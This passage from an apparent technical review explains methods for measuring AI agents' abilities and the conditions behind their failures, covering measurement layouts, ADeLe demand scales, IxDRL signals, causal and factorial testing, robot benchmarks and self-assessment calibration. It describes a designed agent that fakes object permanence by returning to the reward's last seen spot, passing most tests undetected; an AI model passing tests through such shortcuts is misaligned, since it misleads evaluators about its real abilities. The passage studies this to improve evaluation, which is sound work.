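| Noise (0 to 1) | 0.26 ± 0.17 | 0.31 ± 0.13 |

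Juohmaru succeeded less often as rewards became smaller or more distant, and when they started behind it. Sparklemotion's failures followed no such pattern, and it failed on many easy tasks. The agents' noise levels barely reflect this contrast, since they differ by only 0.05, which is well within the uncertainty. A grid of an agent's success rates by reward size and distance would show more clearly than its noise level whether its failures follow a pattern.

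Agents with similar averages can have quite different profiles. The entry cocel succeeded on 36% of the tasks, with a navigation ability of 0.25 and a visual ability of 1.07. Another entry, ocorcoll-AI, succeeded on 39%, with a navigation ability of 1.65 and a visual ability of 0.31. Apparently cocel is stronger at vision and ocorcoll-AI at navigation. But with only 69 results per agent, the estimates are so uncertain that neither difference is twice its standard error.

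Biases can also explain failures. The agent Thursday succeeded on 30% of the tasks and had an estimated bias of 1.14 towards the right. By the navigation formula, it should reach a reward one unit away about 65% of the time if the reward is on its right, but only 16% of the time if it is on its left.

To check the predictions, Burden and colleagues withheld a random 20% of the tasks, inferred the profiles from the rest, and repeated this 15 times. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% for an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0.25. For agents that succeeded on 20% to 70% of the tasks, the layout predicted results better than the agent's average success rate did, but not for the others.

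The formulas partly explain the poor predictions for the best agents. Visual ability cannot exceed 1.9, and σ(1.9) is 0.87, so the layout can never predict more than an 87% chance of success, however large and close the reward, even for an agent that succeeds 99% of the time. The random split also made the test fairly easy. The 69 tasks are 23 arenas in three variants each, so for most withheld tasks, another variant of the same arena was among the remaining tasks.

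### Thirty agents with known abilities

Nobody knows the competitors' true abilities, so the inferred profiles cannot be checked against them. For the second test, Burden and colleagues therefore split into two teams. Team A invented 30 agents and generated their results on 2,188 tasks, some of which required object permanence. These agents were rules that set the probability of passing each task, not neural networks. Team B, which knew the tasks but not the rules, built a layout with seven abilities and tried to describe each agent from its results.

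The tasks came from experiments on animals. In the cup tasks, a reward dropped behind one of several barriers, and the agent had to choose a ramp and could not go back. In the chick tasks, a reward rolled away, the lights went out, and the reward changed direction in the dark, ending up behind a barrier. Control tasks, in which nothing was hidden, tested whether an agent could cross ramps, avoid lava and reach visible rewards.

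Team B's descriptions were correct for about 75% of the agents. These five show where the method worked and where it failed:

| Team A's rule | Team B's description | Brier score of layout | Brier score of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 6 passes 95% of tasks, but 10% if there is lava | Has object permanence, weak with lava | 0.067 | 0.250 |
| Agent 12 does best when the reward is on the right | Biased to the right | 0.218 | 0.235 |
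| Agent 8 passes 95% of tasks, but 10% if a barrier is very green | Slightly weak with lava | 0.109 | 0.103 |
| Agent 23 solves hidden-reward tasks only if they are cup tasks | Weak object permanence, weak on platforms | 0.012 | 0.250 |
| Agent 15 goes to where it last saw the reward | High performer with object permanence | 0.026 | 0.007 |

The method was best at finding a single weakness in an otherwise capable agent, as long as the layout included the relevant feature. Agent 6's estimated ability to handle lava was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its estimates for ramps and platforms were close to 1. The layout left out barrier colour and task type, so Team B could not have described Agents 8 and 23 correctly.

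For the 13 agents whose rules used only features in the layout, the typical error in estimating object permanence was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for all 30 agents. The errors were also smaller for four of the other six abilities, but larger for vision (0.24 against 0.16) and about the same for memory, so a missing feature was not the only source of error.

Agent 15 was one of two that Team A designed to fake object permanence. It went to the place where it last saw the reward, which worked in every task except some of the chick tasks. Only 36 of the 2,188 tasks were chick tasks that required object permanence, so the agent passed about 99% of all tasks, and its few failures hardly affected the estimates. Sorting its results by type of task would have shown that every failure was in a chick task. Burden and colleagues suggest giving more weight to tasks that expose such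 a trick, but an evaluator must think of the trick before knowing which tasks would expose it.

On withheld tasks, the layout predicted results better than the average for 21 of the 30 agents, equally well for four and worse for five. No prediction can beat the average for agents such as Agent 5, which passes every task with a probability of 0.9 regardless of the task's features. These results show that the method can recover abilities when failures follow simple rules, but a trained network's failures may depend on combinations of features that nobody would think to write down.

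In *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested real agents on three object-permanence tasks and a range of control tasks. They used PPO and Dreamer-v3, which also learns a model of its environment. Children did well on all the tasks, while the agents' results were mixed. The control tasks are essential for interpreting such results, because if an agent cannot reach a visible reward, its failure to reach a hidden one does not show whether it understands object permanence.

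### General scales for language models

A measurement layout requires an expert to choose the features and describe every task. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues automated the description of text questions with a system called ADeLe, which they first released in 2025 and presented in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026). They wrote 18 rubrics for demands such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of natural sciences. Each rubric runs from level 0 (no demand) to level 5 and above, with examples at every level. The language model GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five human raters.

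As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l − 1) can answer a question at level l, so about one in 1,000 can answer a question at level 4. The levels depend on human performance rather than on which AI systems take the test, but Zhou and colleagues have not yet calibrated them against data on how many people succeed.

One method of estimating a model's ability on a scale uses the questions at each level whose other demands are no higher than that level. It fits a logistic curve to the success rates, and the ability is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. In a 2025 preprint, Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences and an average score of 62% on the questions used for that estimate. If a test-maker repeated the hardest questions 500 times, the average would fall below 40%, but the ability would stay the same because the success rate at each level would not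 change.

A model's ability levels and a test's demand levels can explain why its scores differ so much on tests that seem similar. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B answered 90.5% of questions correctly on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K but 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard. Its abilities in quantitative reasoning, logical reasoning and abstraction were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, while the demands of OlymMATH Hard are around 4 and sometimes 5.

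Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the demand levels could predict success on new questions. For each of 15 language models, they trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were a question's 18 demand levels and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. They compared the random forest with a language model they had fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text.

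Zhou and colleagues' main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model got right received a higher prediction than one it got wrong. Predicting the average success rate for every question gives an AUROC of 0.5. For new questions from familiar tasks, the demand levels and the fine-tuned model both reached 0.84. For entirely new tasks, the demand levels reached 0.81 and the fine-tuned model 0.79. The demand levels had a clearer advantage in calibration. Their predicted probabilities were off by about 2 percentage points on average, compared with 7.5 for the fine-tuned model. When Zhou and colleagues withheld whole benchmarks, the AUROC for the demand levels fell to 0.75, and the fine-tuned model's fell much further.

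Microsoft's web page *ADeLe* describes the predictions as about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That figure seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks. Its AUROC on new tasks was 0.85. An AUROC of 0.88 also does not mean that 88% of the predictions were correct.

The random forest learns from the model's past results how success varies with the demand levels, without using the ability profile. Its accuracy therefore shows that the levels are informative, but not that the profile is correct. The 15 models are now old, and the strongest, OpenAI's o1, already answered 84% of the questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they have few good questions at level 5 or above, and that their scales do not cover robotics and only partly cover navigation. Someone evaluating a delivery robot would therefore need different scales.

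### From abilities to jobs

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) had language models rate the demands of 19,535 benchmark questions and used a measurement layout to infer the abilities of six systems from Google and OpenAI. They also asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most for their work. For each of their five main activities, employees chose five abilities and divided 100 points among them. A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its abilities, weighted by these points.

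Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first for all 18 activities, and the order of the six systems barely changed between activities. Employees weighted abilities similarly for most activities, with planning, language and several kinds of memory near the top, so the scores are more useful for identifying the strongest system overall than for matching systems to jobs.

The employees rated how important an ability was, not how much of it the work required, so suitability is not a probability of success. They rarely chose object permanence, probably because people use it without noticing. An ability with no points has no effect on the score, even if the work is impossible without it.

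The layout also needs a rule for combining abilities. Suppose a question requires two abilities, and a system's margins are 3 on one and −1 on the other. If strengths fully compensate for weaknesses, the average margin is 1 and the predicted chance of success is 73%. If only the lower margin counts, the chance is 27%. Prunty and colleagues chose a compromise, which gives 42%, because it let them recover the abilities of simulated agents most reliably. They leave open whether real tasks combine abilities this way.

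Prunty and colleagues' formula includes a constant that raises or lowers the chance of success on every question. Raising all of a system's abilities by 1 and lowering the constant by 1 leaves every prediction unchanged, so one system's results show its relative strengths but not its overall level. In simulations of 20 agents, the correlation between true and estimated overall levels was only 0.12 when they estimated a separate constant for each agent, but 0.98 when they used one constant for all the agents.

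The shared constant makes each estimate depend partly on the other systems in the study, which measurement layouts were supposed to avoid. The simulated agents did have the same constant, so the 0.98 does not show that the method would work as well for real systems whose constants differ. Burden and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving the constant out, which amounts to assuming that an agent whose ability exactly matches a demand meets it half the time.

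### When the list of abilities is wrong

All these methods, except purely statistical versions of item response theory, require people to name the relevant abilities or demands in advance. Accurate predictions do not show that they chose the right ones. The layout's predictions for Agent 23 were almost perfect, but Team B was wrong to blame the agent's failures on platforms. The agent could find hidden rewards only in cup tasks, which were also the only hidden-reward tasks without platforms, so either explanation would have predicted the same results. Somebody who believed Team B might have trained the agent to cross platforms, which would not have helped.

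The language-model results have the same limitation. Zhou and colleagues found that six of their 18 ability scales predicted success about as well as all 18, so predictive accuracy gives little reason to prefer the longer list. Prunty and colleagues also began with 18 abilities. They dropped two because their two AI raters disagreed on the demand levels, and merged the other 16 into eight because difficult questions tended to require many abilities at once. Similarly, if every distant reward in a test is also small, no statistical method can determine from the results whether an agent has trouble with distance or with size.

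People usually name abilities that they would use themselves, but a machine may solve the task in some other way. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where people rely on planning and AI systems may rely more on patterns in their training data. Similarly, Agent 15 solved nearly all the hidden-reward tasks by returning to a location, without any representation of a hidden object.

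Burden and colleagues recommend treating uncertain ability estimates as a sign that the layout lacks an important ability or that there are too few tasks. This check would have missed the misleading object permanence estimate for Agent 15, because all of that agent's estimates were precise. A better check is to sort the failures by features the layout leaves out, such as colour or type of task. If the failures cluster, the layout is incomplete.

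The evaluator can then design tasks for which the competing explanations predict different results. For Agent 23, one such task would be a cup task with a platform. The agent should fail if platforms are the problem and succeed if it can handle any cup task. For Agent 15, the evaluator would need more tasks in which the reward moves after it disappears. More tasks of the common types would only have made Team B more confident that the agent had object permanence.

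## Which conditions decide whether the agent succeeds?

Anyone sending an agent out on a rainy night needs to know how rain and darkness affect it. In January 2019, DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme called Competency-Aware Machine Learning to work on this problem. DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) gives the example of a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars at night in the rain. The first car distinguishes people from objects with 90% accuracy and has done the task more than 1,000 times. The second is 99% accurate but has done it fewer than 100 times.

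If these figures mean that the first car succeeded in 900 of 1,000 attempts and the second in 98 of 99, the 95% Wilson intervals are about 88% to 92% for the first car and 94.5% to 99.8% for the second. The passenger should therefore take the second car, provided that rain and darkness are the conditions that matter. The 99% may not apply if the second car was tested on lit streets and tonight's road is unlit.

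The programme, which DARPA's *CAML* lists as complete, aimed to develop learning systems that could identify their abilities, the conditions under which they had learned them, and the situations that suit each of their strategies. It funded work at the research institute SRI International and the defence company BAE Systems.

### Seven signals from inside the agent

SRI's toolkit, IxDRL, looks for these conditions with the help of the agent's own networks:

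1. Run the trained agent many times from varied starting conditions and record the traces.
2. At every step, read the outputs of its networks, such as the estimated value of the state and the probability of each action.
3. Convert these outputs into as many as seven signals, on a scale from −1 to 1.
4. Group traces with similar signals and look for what the episodes in each group have in common.
5. Train a second model to predict each signal from features of the task, and find out which features it relies on.

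| Signal | Intended meaning | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Value | How well the agent expects to do | Estimated return, rescaled to the range found in all its traces |
| Goal conduciveness | Whether its prospects are improving | Slope of the estimated value over the last few steps |
| Confidence | How decisively it chooses an action | Evenness of the action probabilities |
| Riskiness | How much the choice of action matters | Gap between the values of the best and worst actions, or between the two highest action probabilities |
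| Incongruity | Whether the result of a step was a surprise | Error in the value estimate |
| Stochasticity | How random the environment is | Spread of the predicted outcomes |
| Familiarity | How well the agent knows the situation | Agreement among several learned models of the environment |

For an agent with n possible actions, confidence is

confidence = 1 − 2J, where J = −(1 / log n) · Σ p(a) log p(a)

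and p(a) is the probability of action a. With four actions, confidence is 1 if the agent is certain to choose one of them, 0 if it is split evenly between two, and −1 if all four are equally likely.

Incongruity compares what the agent expected before a step with what it got:

incongruity = r + γV(s_now) − V(s_before)

Suppose an agent expects a return of 10, receives a reward of 1, and then expects a further 6. With γ at 0.99, incongruity is 1 + 5.94 − 10, or −3.06, so the step went worse than the agent expected. The toolkit divides this number by the range of rewards in the task.

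Familiarity needs K models that have each learned from a different sample of the agent's experience to predict the next state:

familiarity = 1 − (2/K²) · Σ d(i, j)

Here d(i, j) is the distance between the predictions of models i and j, from 0 to 1, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs. If five models all differ from one another by 0.1, familiarity is 0.84. Models that agree can still be wrong. For example, five models trained only on dry floors may all make the same wrong prediction for a wet one.

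Riskiness is flawed when calculated from action probabilities, because the formula uses only the two most likely actions. An agent that chooses evenly between two safe actions and never takes two disastrous ones gets the lowest possible riskiness.

### Three agents and their confidence

Sequeira and Gervasio tried the toolkit on three agents that they had deliberately trained to perform below the best possible level, and recorded 1,000 traces of each. One agent played Breakout, an Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, and its scores were erratic (110 on average, with a standard deviation of 143). Another controlled Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, and reliably earned about 3,415 (with a standard deviation of 105).

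The third agent fought battles in StarCraft II. Its units start at the bottom of a map and have to destroy an enemy command centre at the top. Three lanes lead there, and obstacles may block any of them. The side lanes contain guarded buildings that bring reinforcements when the agent captures them. A factory brings tanks, and a Starport brings aircraft, which can fly over obstacles and which the command centre's defenders can't shoot down. The game randomises the agent's starting units, the obstacles and the number of enemies. The agent won 36% of its battles, lost all its units in 25% and ran out of time in 39%.

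Hopper performed best of the three agents, but its average confidence was only −0.8, compared with about 0 for the StarCraft agent, so confidence is not a reliable measure of an agent's chance of success. Confidence measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices across actions, and an agent may spread them evenly because several actions work equally well. Hopper's confidence in controlling its foot rose to about 0.3 as it prepared to jump and was lowest in mid-air, where moving the foot makes little difference. Hopper's learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, also rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied, which probably lowered its confidence further.

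Other signals are also a doubtful basis for comparing agents. The toolkit rescales value separately for each agent, so a poor agent that spends most of its time near its own best level would get a high value. Changes within one agent's traces, such as Hopper's cycle of confidence, are more informative.

### Grouping the traces

Each Breakout trace covers one life, not a whole game. Sequeira and Gervasio averaged each signal over each of these traces and grouped traces with similar averages.

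| Traces | Average lives left | Score | Length in steps | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 451 | 3.5 | 12 ± 13 | 248 ± 238 | Early in the game, little progress |
| 226 | 3.7 | 318 ± 29 | 2,879 ± 1,131 | Early in the game, much progress |
| 70 | 1 | 359 ± 0 | 740 ± 0 | The ball got above the wall and destroyed it from the top |
| 190 | 0.3 | 29 ± 15 | 332 ± 181 | Late in the game, few bricks left |
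| 63 | 2 | 37 ± 0 | 166 ± 0 | Few bricks left, ball lost at the lower right |

Within each of two of the groups, every trace has the same score and length. The agent probably repeated one sequence of play exactly in all 70 traces of the first group and a different one in all 63 traces of the second. If so, these 133 traces contain only two independent observations.

The number of groups was also a choice. The silhouette coefficient, a standard guide, compares a trace's average distance a to the others in its group with its average distance b to the nearest other group:

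silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average silhouette over all traces was highest with 14 groups, but Sequeira and Gervasio used five because that better balanced the number of groups against their sizes. Repeated play may partly explain the high score for 14. When a group contains only identical traces, the mean distance between them (a) is 0 and each has the maximum silhouette of 1, so giving each repeated sequence its own group tends to raise the average.

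The groups reflect stages of the game as much as conditions that help or hinder the agent. Each life begins with the bricks left from previous lives. When few bricks remain, the ball hits one less often, so the low scores of the 190 late traces do not necessarily mean the agent returned the ball less reliably. To find out whether a nearly empty wall makes the agent miss the ball, an evaluator would have to start the agent with such walls and count the misses.

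Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022), in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sorted StarCraft traces into seven groups by comparing whole sequences of signals. The traces split first by a starting condition, whether the agent's infantry were Marines or Marauders. The game chooses this type at random, so the agent's own play cannot have produced the split. The grouping shows that the agent behaves differently with the two types, but not which of them wins more often.

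The groups also differed in the reinforcements the agent received. Average value was about 0 in the two groups where the agent gained aircraft and between −0.39 and −0.71 in the rest. In groups where it gained tanks, confidence was low and the tanks mostly wandered around, so Sequeira and colleagues infer that the agent had not learned to use them.

### Which features predict the signals?

The toolkit uses SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction among its inputs, to find the features behind each signal. Suppose a model's prediction rises by 0.4 when it is given only the fact that the agent has aircraft, by 0.2 when given only the fact that the enemy is weak, and by 1.0 when given both. Aircraft add 0.4 if they are included first and 0.8 if they are included second, so their SHAP value is the average, 0.6. The weak enemy gets the remaining 0.4.

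Sequeira and Gervasio described every step of the StarCraft battles with 529 features, such as distances, the health of each force and the orders to each type of unit. They trained surrogate models made of many small decision trees to predict the signals from these features. The features that most affected predicted value were the distance to the command centre, the health of both forces, and whether the agent was attacking the centre. During an attack, value rose as the agent's units got closer.

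Researchers can also use SHAP to examine a single moment. In one battle, the agent's confidence in using its aircraft suddenly dropped at about step 85. The replay and the SHAP values linked the drop to the aircraft turning away from the command centre while the ground units attacked enemy infantry. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest keeping ground units out of combat once the agent has aircraft, an idea that could be tested in another set of battles.

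SHAP explains only how the surrogate model predicts a signal, and that signal may not track the agent's success. For example, confidence did not track success in Hopper. Sequeira and Gervasio also tested the surrogates leniently, by withholding a random 20% of the time steps instead of whole battles. Consecutive steps are nearly identical, so the training data contained close copies of most test steps. Even so, the surrogates predicted goal conduciveness and incongruity too poorly to be useful.

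Nobody tested whether the toolkit helps people judge an agent. In 2020, Sequeira and Gervasio showed people video clips chosen using an earlier set of signals, and the variety of signals helped viewers understand what agents could do. That study did not cover the trace groups or the SHAP charts.

### Conditions from images and starting positions

The BAE team studied a supervised vision network, not a reinforcement learning agent. The network learned to estimate the distance to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car (Planer and Sierchio, 2022, *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*). The team generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them.

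To find the conditions that mattered, researchers on the BAE project used a topic model. This method from text analysis treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together. The researchers applied it to images, with small visual features in place of words. In one example, the software automatically attached the word "volcano" to a topic that was common in a simulated lava landscape (Allen, 2021, *Towards Trust and Transparency in Deep Learning Systems*, a University of Maryland dissertation by the project's leader).

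Planer and Sierchio report that the system identified more than 95% of the conditions that affected competence. It also predicted which of several internal strategies the network would use with 90% accuracy, and with 100% accuracy on the easier task of predicting a range of likely strategies. An evaluator can calculate the 95% figure only where the true conditions are known, as in a simulator. A topic can merge conditions that always coincide, such as rain and darkness if it rains in every night-time image.

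Allen also studied a reinforcement learning agent that chases a moving target on a flat map. The agent wins if it gets within 50 metres, and loses if the target is more than 1,200 metres away or 500 seconds pass. Allen ran 5,000 games with random starting positions and target speeds, and charted the success rate by initial distance and speed. The agent did best when it started close to a slow target. Two cells of the chart seemed to break the pattern, but each covered only five games, with two successes in one cell and three in the other. The Wilson interval for three successes out of five is 23% to 88%, so these cells are weak evidence against the pattern.

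The dissertation also groups games by the activity of the agent's neurons. Each game yielded 351,000 numbers, which Allen compressed to two before sorting the games into 13 groups. In three groups, the agent won every game. However, the usual criterion allowed 9 to 14 groups, and Allen chose 13 because it best separated wins from losses. The groups would therefore look more closely tied to success in these games than in new ones.

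Allen's measure of "commitment" has a similar problem. Commitment is higher when neuron activity fluctuates less between a given moment and the end of the game, and it was higher in games the agent won. But a capture ends the game, so a quick win leaves less time for fluctuation, and high commitment may partly be a result of winning. Nobody can calculate it until the game is over.

### Why traces alone cannot identify causes

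*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes association, intervention and counterfactual reasoning. Recorded traces show associations. For example, the StarCraft agent predicts better results when it has aircraft. An intervention would show what happens if someone gives the agent aircraft, while a counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular battle if conditions had been different.

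The agent has to capture a Starport to get aircraft, so they are not a starting condition. An agent with a strong starting force is more likely to capture the Starport, and may be more likely to destroy the command centre even without aircraft. The starting force would then be a confounder, because it would affect both whether the agent gets aircraft and whether it destroys the command centre.

Suppose that half of the battles have a strong start and that aircraft have no effect on who wins. The agent wins 80% of battles with a strong start and 20% of those with a weak one. It gains aircraft in 90% of battles with a strong start and 10% of those with a weak one. Nine out of ten battles with aircraft therefore had a strong start, so the agent wins 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%, or 74%, of them. It wins 26% of battles without aircraft, so the traces show a difference of 48 percentage points that aircraft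 did not cause.

Aircraft are probably useful in the real game, since they fly over obstacles and the defenders cannot hit them. That would make them a mediator, a step through which a starting condition affects the result. If a strong force wins mainly by capturing aircraft, an evaluator who compares only battles with aircraft will wrongly conclude that the starting force hardly matters.

The StarCraft battle allows a fairer comparison because capturing a building sometimes brings no reinforcements. If this happens at random, an evaluator can take only the battles in which the agent captured the Starport and compare those where aircraft arrived with those where they did not. The two sets would have had equally good starts on average.

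### Varying the starting conditions independently

A more general remedy is to set the conditions instead of waiting for them to occur. One coin toss decides whether the agent starts with aircraft, and another decides whether obstacles block its lane. The agent's skill then cannot influence either condition. (This measures the effect of having aircraft, which can differ from the effect of capturing them, because a capture costs time and units.) Statisticians call a test that covers every combination of conditions a factorial design. Suppose it gives these success rates:

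| | Open lane | Blocked lane | Loss from the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without aircraft | 70% | 10% | 60 points |
| With aircraft | 90% | 85% | 5 points |

A blocked lane causes an average loss of 32.5 points, which is far from the loss in either row. The block severely hurts ground units but hardly matters once the agent can fly. The two conditions interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. The average also depends on the mix of battles, and would be 54.5 points if only 10% of them included aircraft.

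Changing one condition at a time would miss the interaction between the blocked lane and the aircraft. With an open lane and no aircraft, the agent succeeds 70% of the time. Blocking the lane alone lowers that rate by 60 points, and adding aircraft alone raises it by 20. Summing these effects predicts a 30% success rate with both, but the true rate is 85%.

Interactions take more data to measure than averages. With 100 episodes in each of the four cells, the standard error of the average loss is about 3.6 points. The interaction, which is the difference between the two losses, is 55 points, with a standard error of about 7.2 points. The evaluator would need four times as many episodes to measure the interaction as precisely as the average.

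The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with two settings each have 1,024 combinations. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), 121 object positions and three table heights alone make 363 combinations, too many to test repeatedly on a physical robot, so the method tries to estimate performance in all of them from as few trials as possible. In a simulator, an evaluator can pick a random setting for every condition in each episode, which then provides information about all the conditions.

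*Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) ran a smaller test on physical robots, with at least 20 runs of each of two policies for each of twelve changes to the environment. This gives a rough success rate for each change but no information about combinations. Testing all 66 pairs 20 times each would take 1,320 more episodes per policy.

An evaluator cannot always change one condition alone. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulator of industrial tasks, notes that moving a fixture may also mean moving the parts, their supports and the space the robot needs to reach them. To isolate one condition, the evaluator needs scenarios that differ only in that condition.

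### Combined changes in robot tests

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements and mostly learn from demonstrations. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 97.1% of the original simulated tasks. Its success rate was 92.4% with new backgrounds, 59.7% with a different camera view and 37.2% when the robot arm started in a different position.

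They then combined six kinds of change in pairs, with 2,000 trials for each test. Success with both changes was consistently lower than the separate results predicted. Their measure of interaction has the same sign as

s(both) · s(neither) − s(first only) · s(second only)

where s is the success rate. It is zero if each change removes the same fraction of successes whether or not the other is present.

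Whether two changes interact can depend on this choice of scale. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time, and each change alone reduces this to 60%. With both changes, the success rate should be 40% if their effects multiply, or 30% if they add. A result of 35% is worse than expected under the first rule and better than expected under the second. In the aircraft example, the interaction is so large that the conclusion is the same under both rules.

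A change can have little effect on an agent's success because the agent ignores what changed. Rewording the instructions reduced success less than most other changes, in OpenVLA-OFT's case because the model largely ignored them. It did about as well on one set of tasks with no instruction at all, and its success rate fell almost to zero when Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene.

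A newer model in *RoboSeed* (2026) succeeded in 96.75% of the standard tasks and 80.03% of the altered ones. According to *RoboSeed*, the categories of change differ in difficulty, so comparing them does not establish causes.

*RoboLab* (2026) instead asks which conditions were common among successes. Successful episodes had the robot's wrist camera close to its usual position, while the external camera could move more freely. Such a result requires even sampling, because

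P(condition | success) ∝ P(success | condition) · P(condition)

If an evaluator tests one camera position ten times as often as another, the first position will be more common among the successes even if camera position doesn't affect whether the agent succeeds.

### Intervening during an episode

Starting conditions cannot explain every failure, since an agent can begin well and make a mistake halfway through. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a small random shift to every action and records the effect on the return. Because the shifts are random, a confounder cannot explain their relation to the return. The method then learns a summary of the episode that accounts for as much of that effect as possible.

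One agent had learned to swing a pendulum upright. The task is the same in both directions, but the method showed that the agent did better swinging clockwise, and directly comparing starts from the left and the right confirmed this. A second agent let the pendulum tip over in one direction, and the method correctly showed that pushing the other way near the top would have helped.

The method also showed that, in robot table tennis, balls were harder to return when they travelled towards the outside edge of the table or bounced close to the net. Random shifts to the robot's actions cannot change where a ball machine sends the ball, so this finding relies on the variation between launches. Kekić and colleagues checked it against 400 missed balls, which tended to pass above the racket and on its outer side. They tested the method only on continuous actions, and images would need extra processing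 before the method could use them.

For agents built on language models, researchers can replay a failure and change a single step. *ReplayRCA* (2026) restores the state just before a suspected mistake, replaces the action, and lets the agent continue five times. It also replays the original action five times as a placebo, because an agent that makes random choices might succeed on a second attempt anyway. If the agent succeeds in four of five runs with the new action and three of five with the old one, the estimated effect is 20 percentage points rather than 80, and with so few runs that difference could easily be due to chance. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) uses a similar comparison for agents on computer security tasks, with a baseline, a rescue and a placebo run for every seed.

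Pakdamansavoji (2026), in *CALVIN-MAX*, applied matched runs to ten robot policies, most of them not products of reinforcement learning. Each robot carries out up to five instructions in a row, so its own earlier actions determine the scene in which a later one begins. Pakdamansavoji deals with this by replaying the same actions up to the chosen instruction and then running it in three ways: without a change, with a change present from the start of the instruction, and with the same change arriving while the robot is moving. The total effect divides exactly into two parts:

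S(during) − S(none) = [ S(start) − S(none) ] + [ S(during) − S(start) ]

S is the success rate. The first part is how much the changed scene lowers it, and the second is the effect of encountering the change mid-movement.

Every policy's success rate fell by 4.4 to 9.9 points after a change in mid-movement. Changes to what the robot saw, such as a shifted camera, reduced success by 5.4 points less when they came in mid-movement than when they were there from the start, probably because the robot had already made progress. For physical changes, such as a moved target, timing had no detectable effect. Pakdamansavoji formed these hypotheses from 672 cases and fixed them before running the 1,526 test cases for each policy, which avoids the circularity in Allen's choice of 13 groups.

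The matched runs also show how a change affects the next instruction. Pakdamansavoji took the cases in which a policy completed the affected instruction both with and without the change, and found that the policy was 5.0 to 16.8 points less likely to complete the next instruction if the change had occurred. This comparison requires matched runs because robots that succeed despite a change may have had easier scenes to begin with, and ordinary traces don't show whether the same robot would also have succeeded in the same scene without the change.

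## Can an agent predict its own success?

The methods described so far require an evaluator to run the agent and record how often it succeeds, but a deployed agent will also meet scenarios that nobody has tested. Some researchers therefore want the agent itself to estimate the probability that it will reach a given outcome, such as delivering a parcel within ten minutes. This estimate is a forecast of its competence C(π, c) in the scenario it faces. It differs from IxDRL's confidence signal, which measures how decisively an agent chooses its actions and was low for the Hopper agent even though it performed reliably.

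*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) distinguishes assessments made before, during and after a task. Assessments before the task help a person decide whether to delegate it, and those during the task help them decide whether to take over.

### What makes a forecast good?

A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability. Take agent A from the delivery example, which succeeds in 95% of quiet buildings and 25% of crowded ones, and suppose the two kinds are equally common. Here are three ways it could forecast its success:

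| Forecast in quiet buildings | Forecast in crowded buildings | Calibrated? | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | Yes | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| 95% | 25% | Yes | 0.86 | 0.118 |
| 99% | 60% | No | 0.86 | 0.180 |

The first forecast is perfectly calibrated because it matches the agent's overall success rate of 60%, but it does not help decide where to send the robot. The third is far too optimistic about crowded buildings but still ranks the two kinds of building correctly. AUROC measures only this ability to rank, called discrimination.

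The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and result, depends on both properties. If every scenario that receives the same forecast has the same true success rate,

Brier score = p(1 − p) − spread + miscalibration

where p is the overall success rate, "spread" is the variance of the true success rates between scenarios with different forecasts, and "miscalibration" is the average squared gap between forecast and true rate. For the three rows, this gives 0.24, then 0.24 − 0.1225, then 0.24 − 0.1225 + 0.062.

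Another common measure, the expected calibration error, sorts forecasts into bins and averages the gap between the mean forecast and the success rate in each bin. It doesn't measure discrimination, so an agent that succeeds 60% of the time would get a perfect score of 0 by always forecasting 60%.

### Simulating many futures

An agent with a world model, which predicts how its actions will change the environment, can simulate a task before attempting it. Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method of this kind, called generalised outcome assessment (GOA):

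1. Simulate the task many times, choosing actions the way the agent would.
2. Record an outcome the user cares about, and rank its possible values from worst to best.
3. Ask the user for the lowest acceptable value, z\*.
4. Compare the simulated outcomes that reach z\* with those that fall short.

With P(z) as the share of simulations that end in outcome z, the comparison is

U = Σ (z − z\* + 1) · P(z), over outcomes at or above z\*

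L = Σ (z\* − z) · P(z), over outcomes below z\*

GOA = (U − L) / (U + L)

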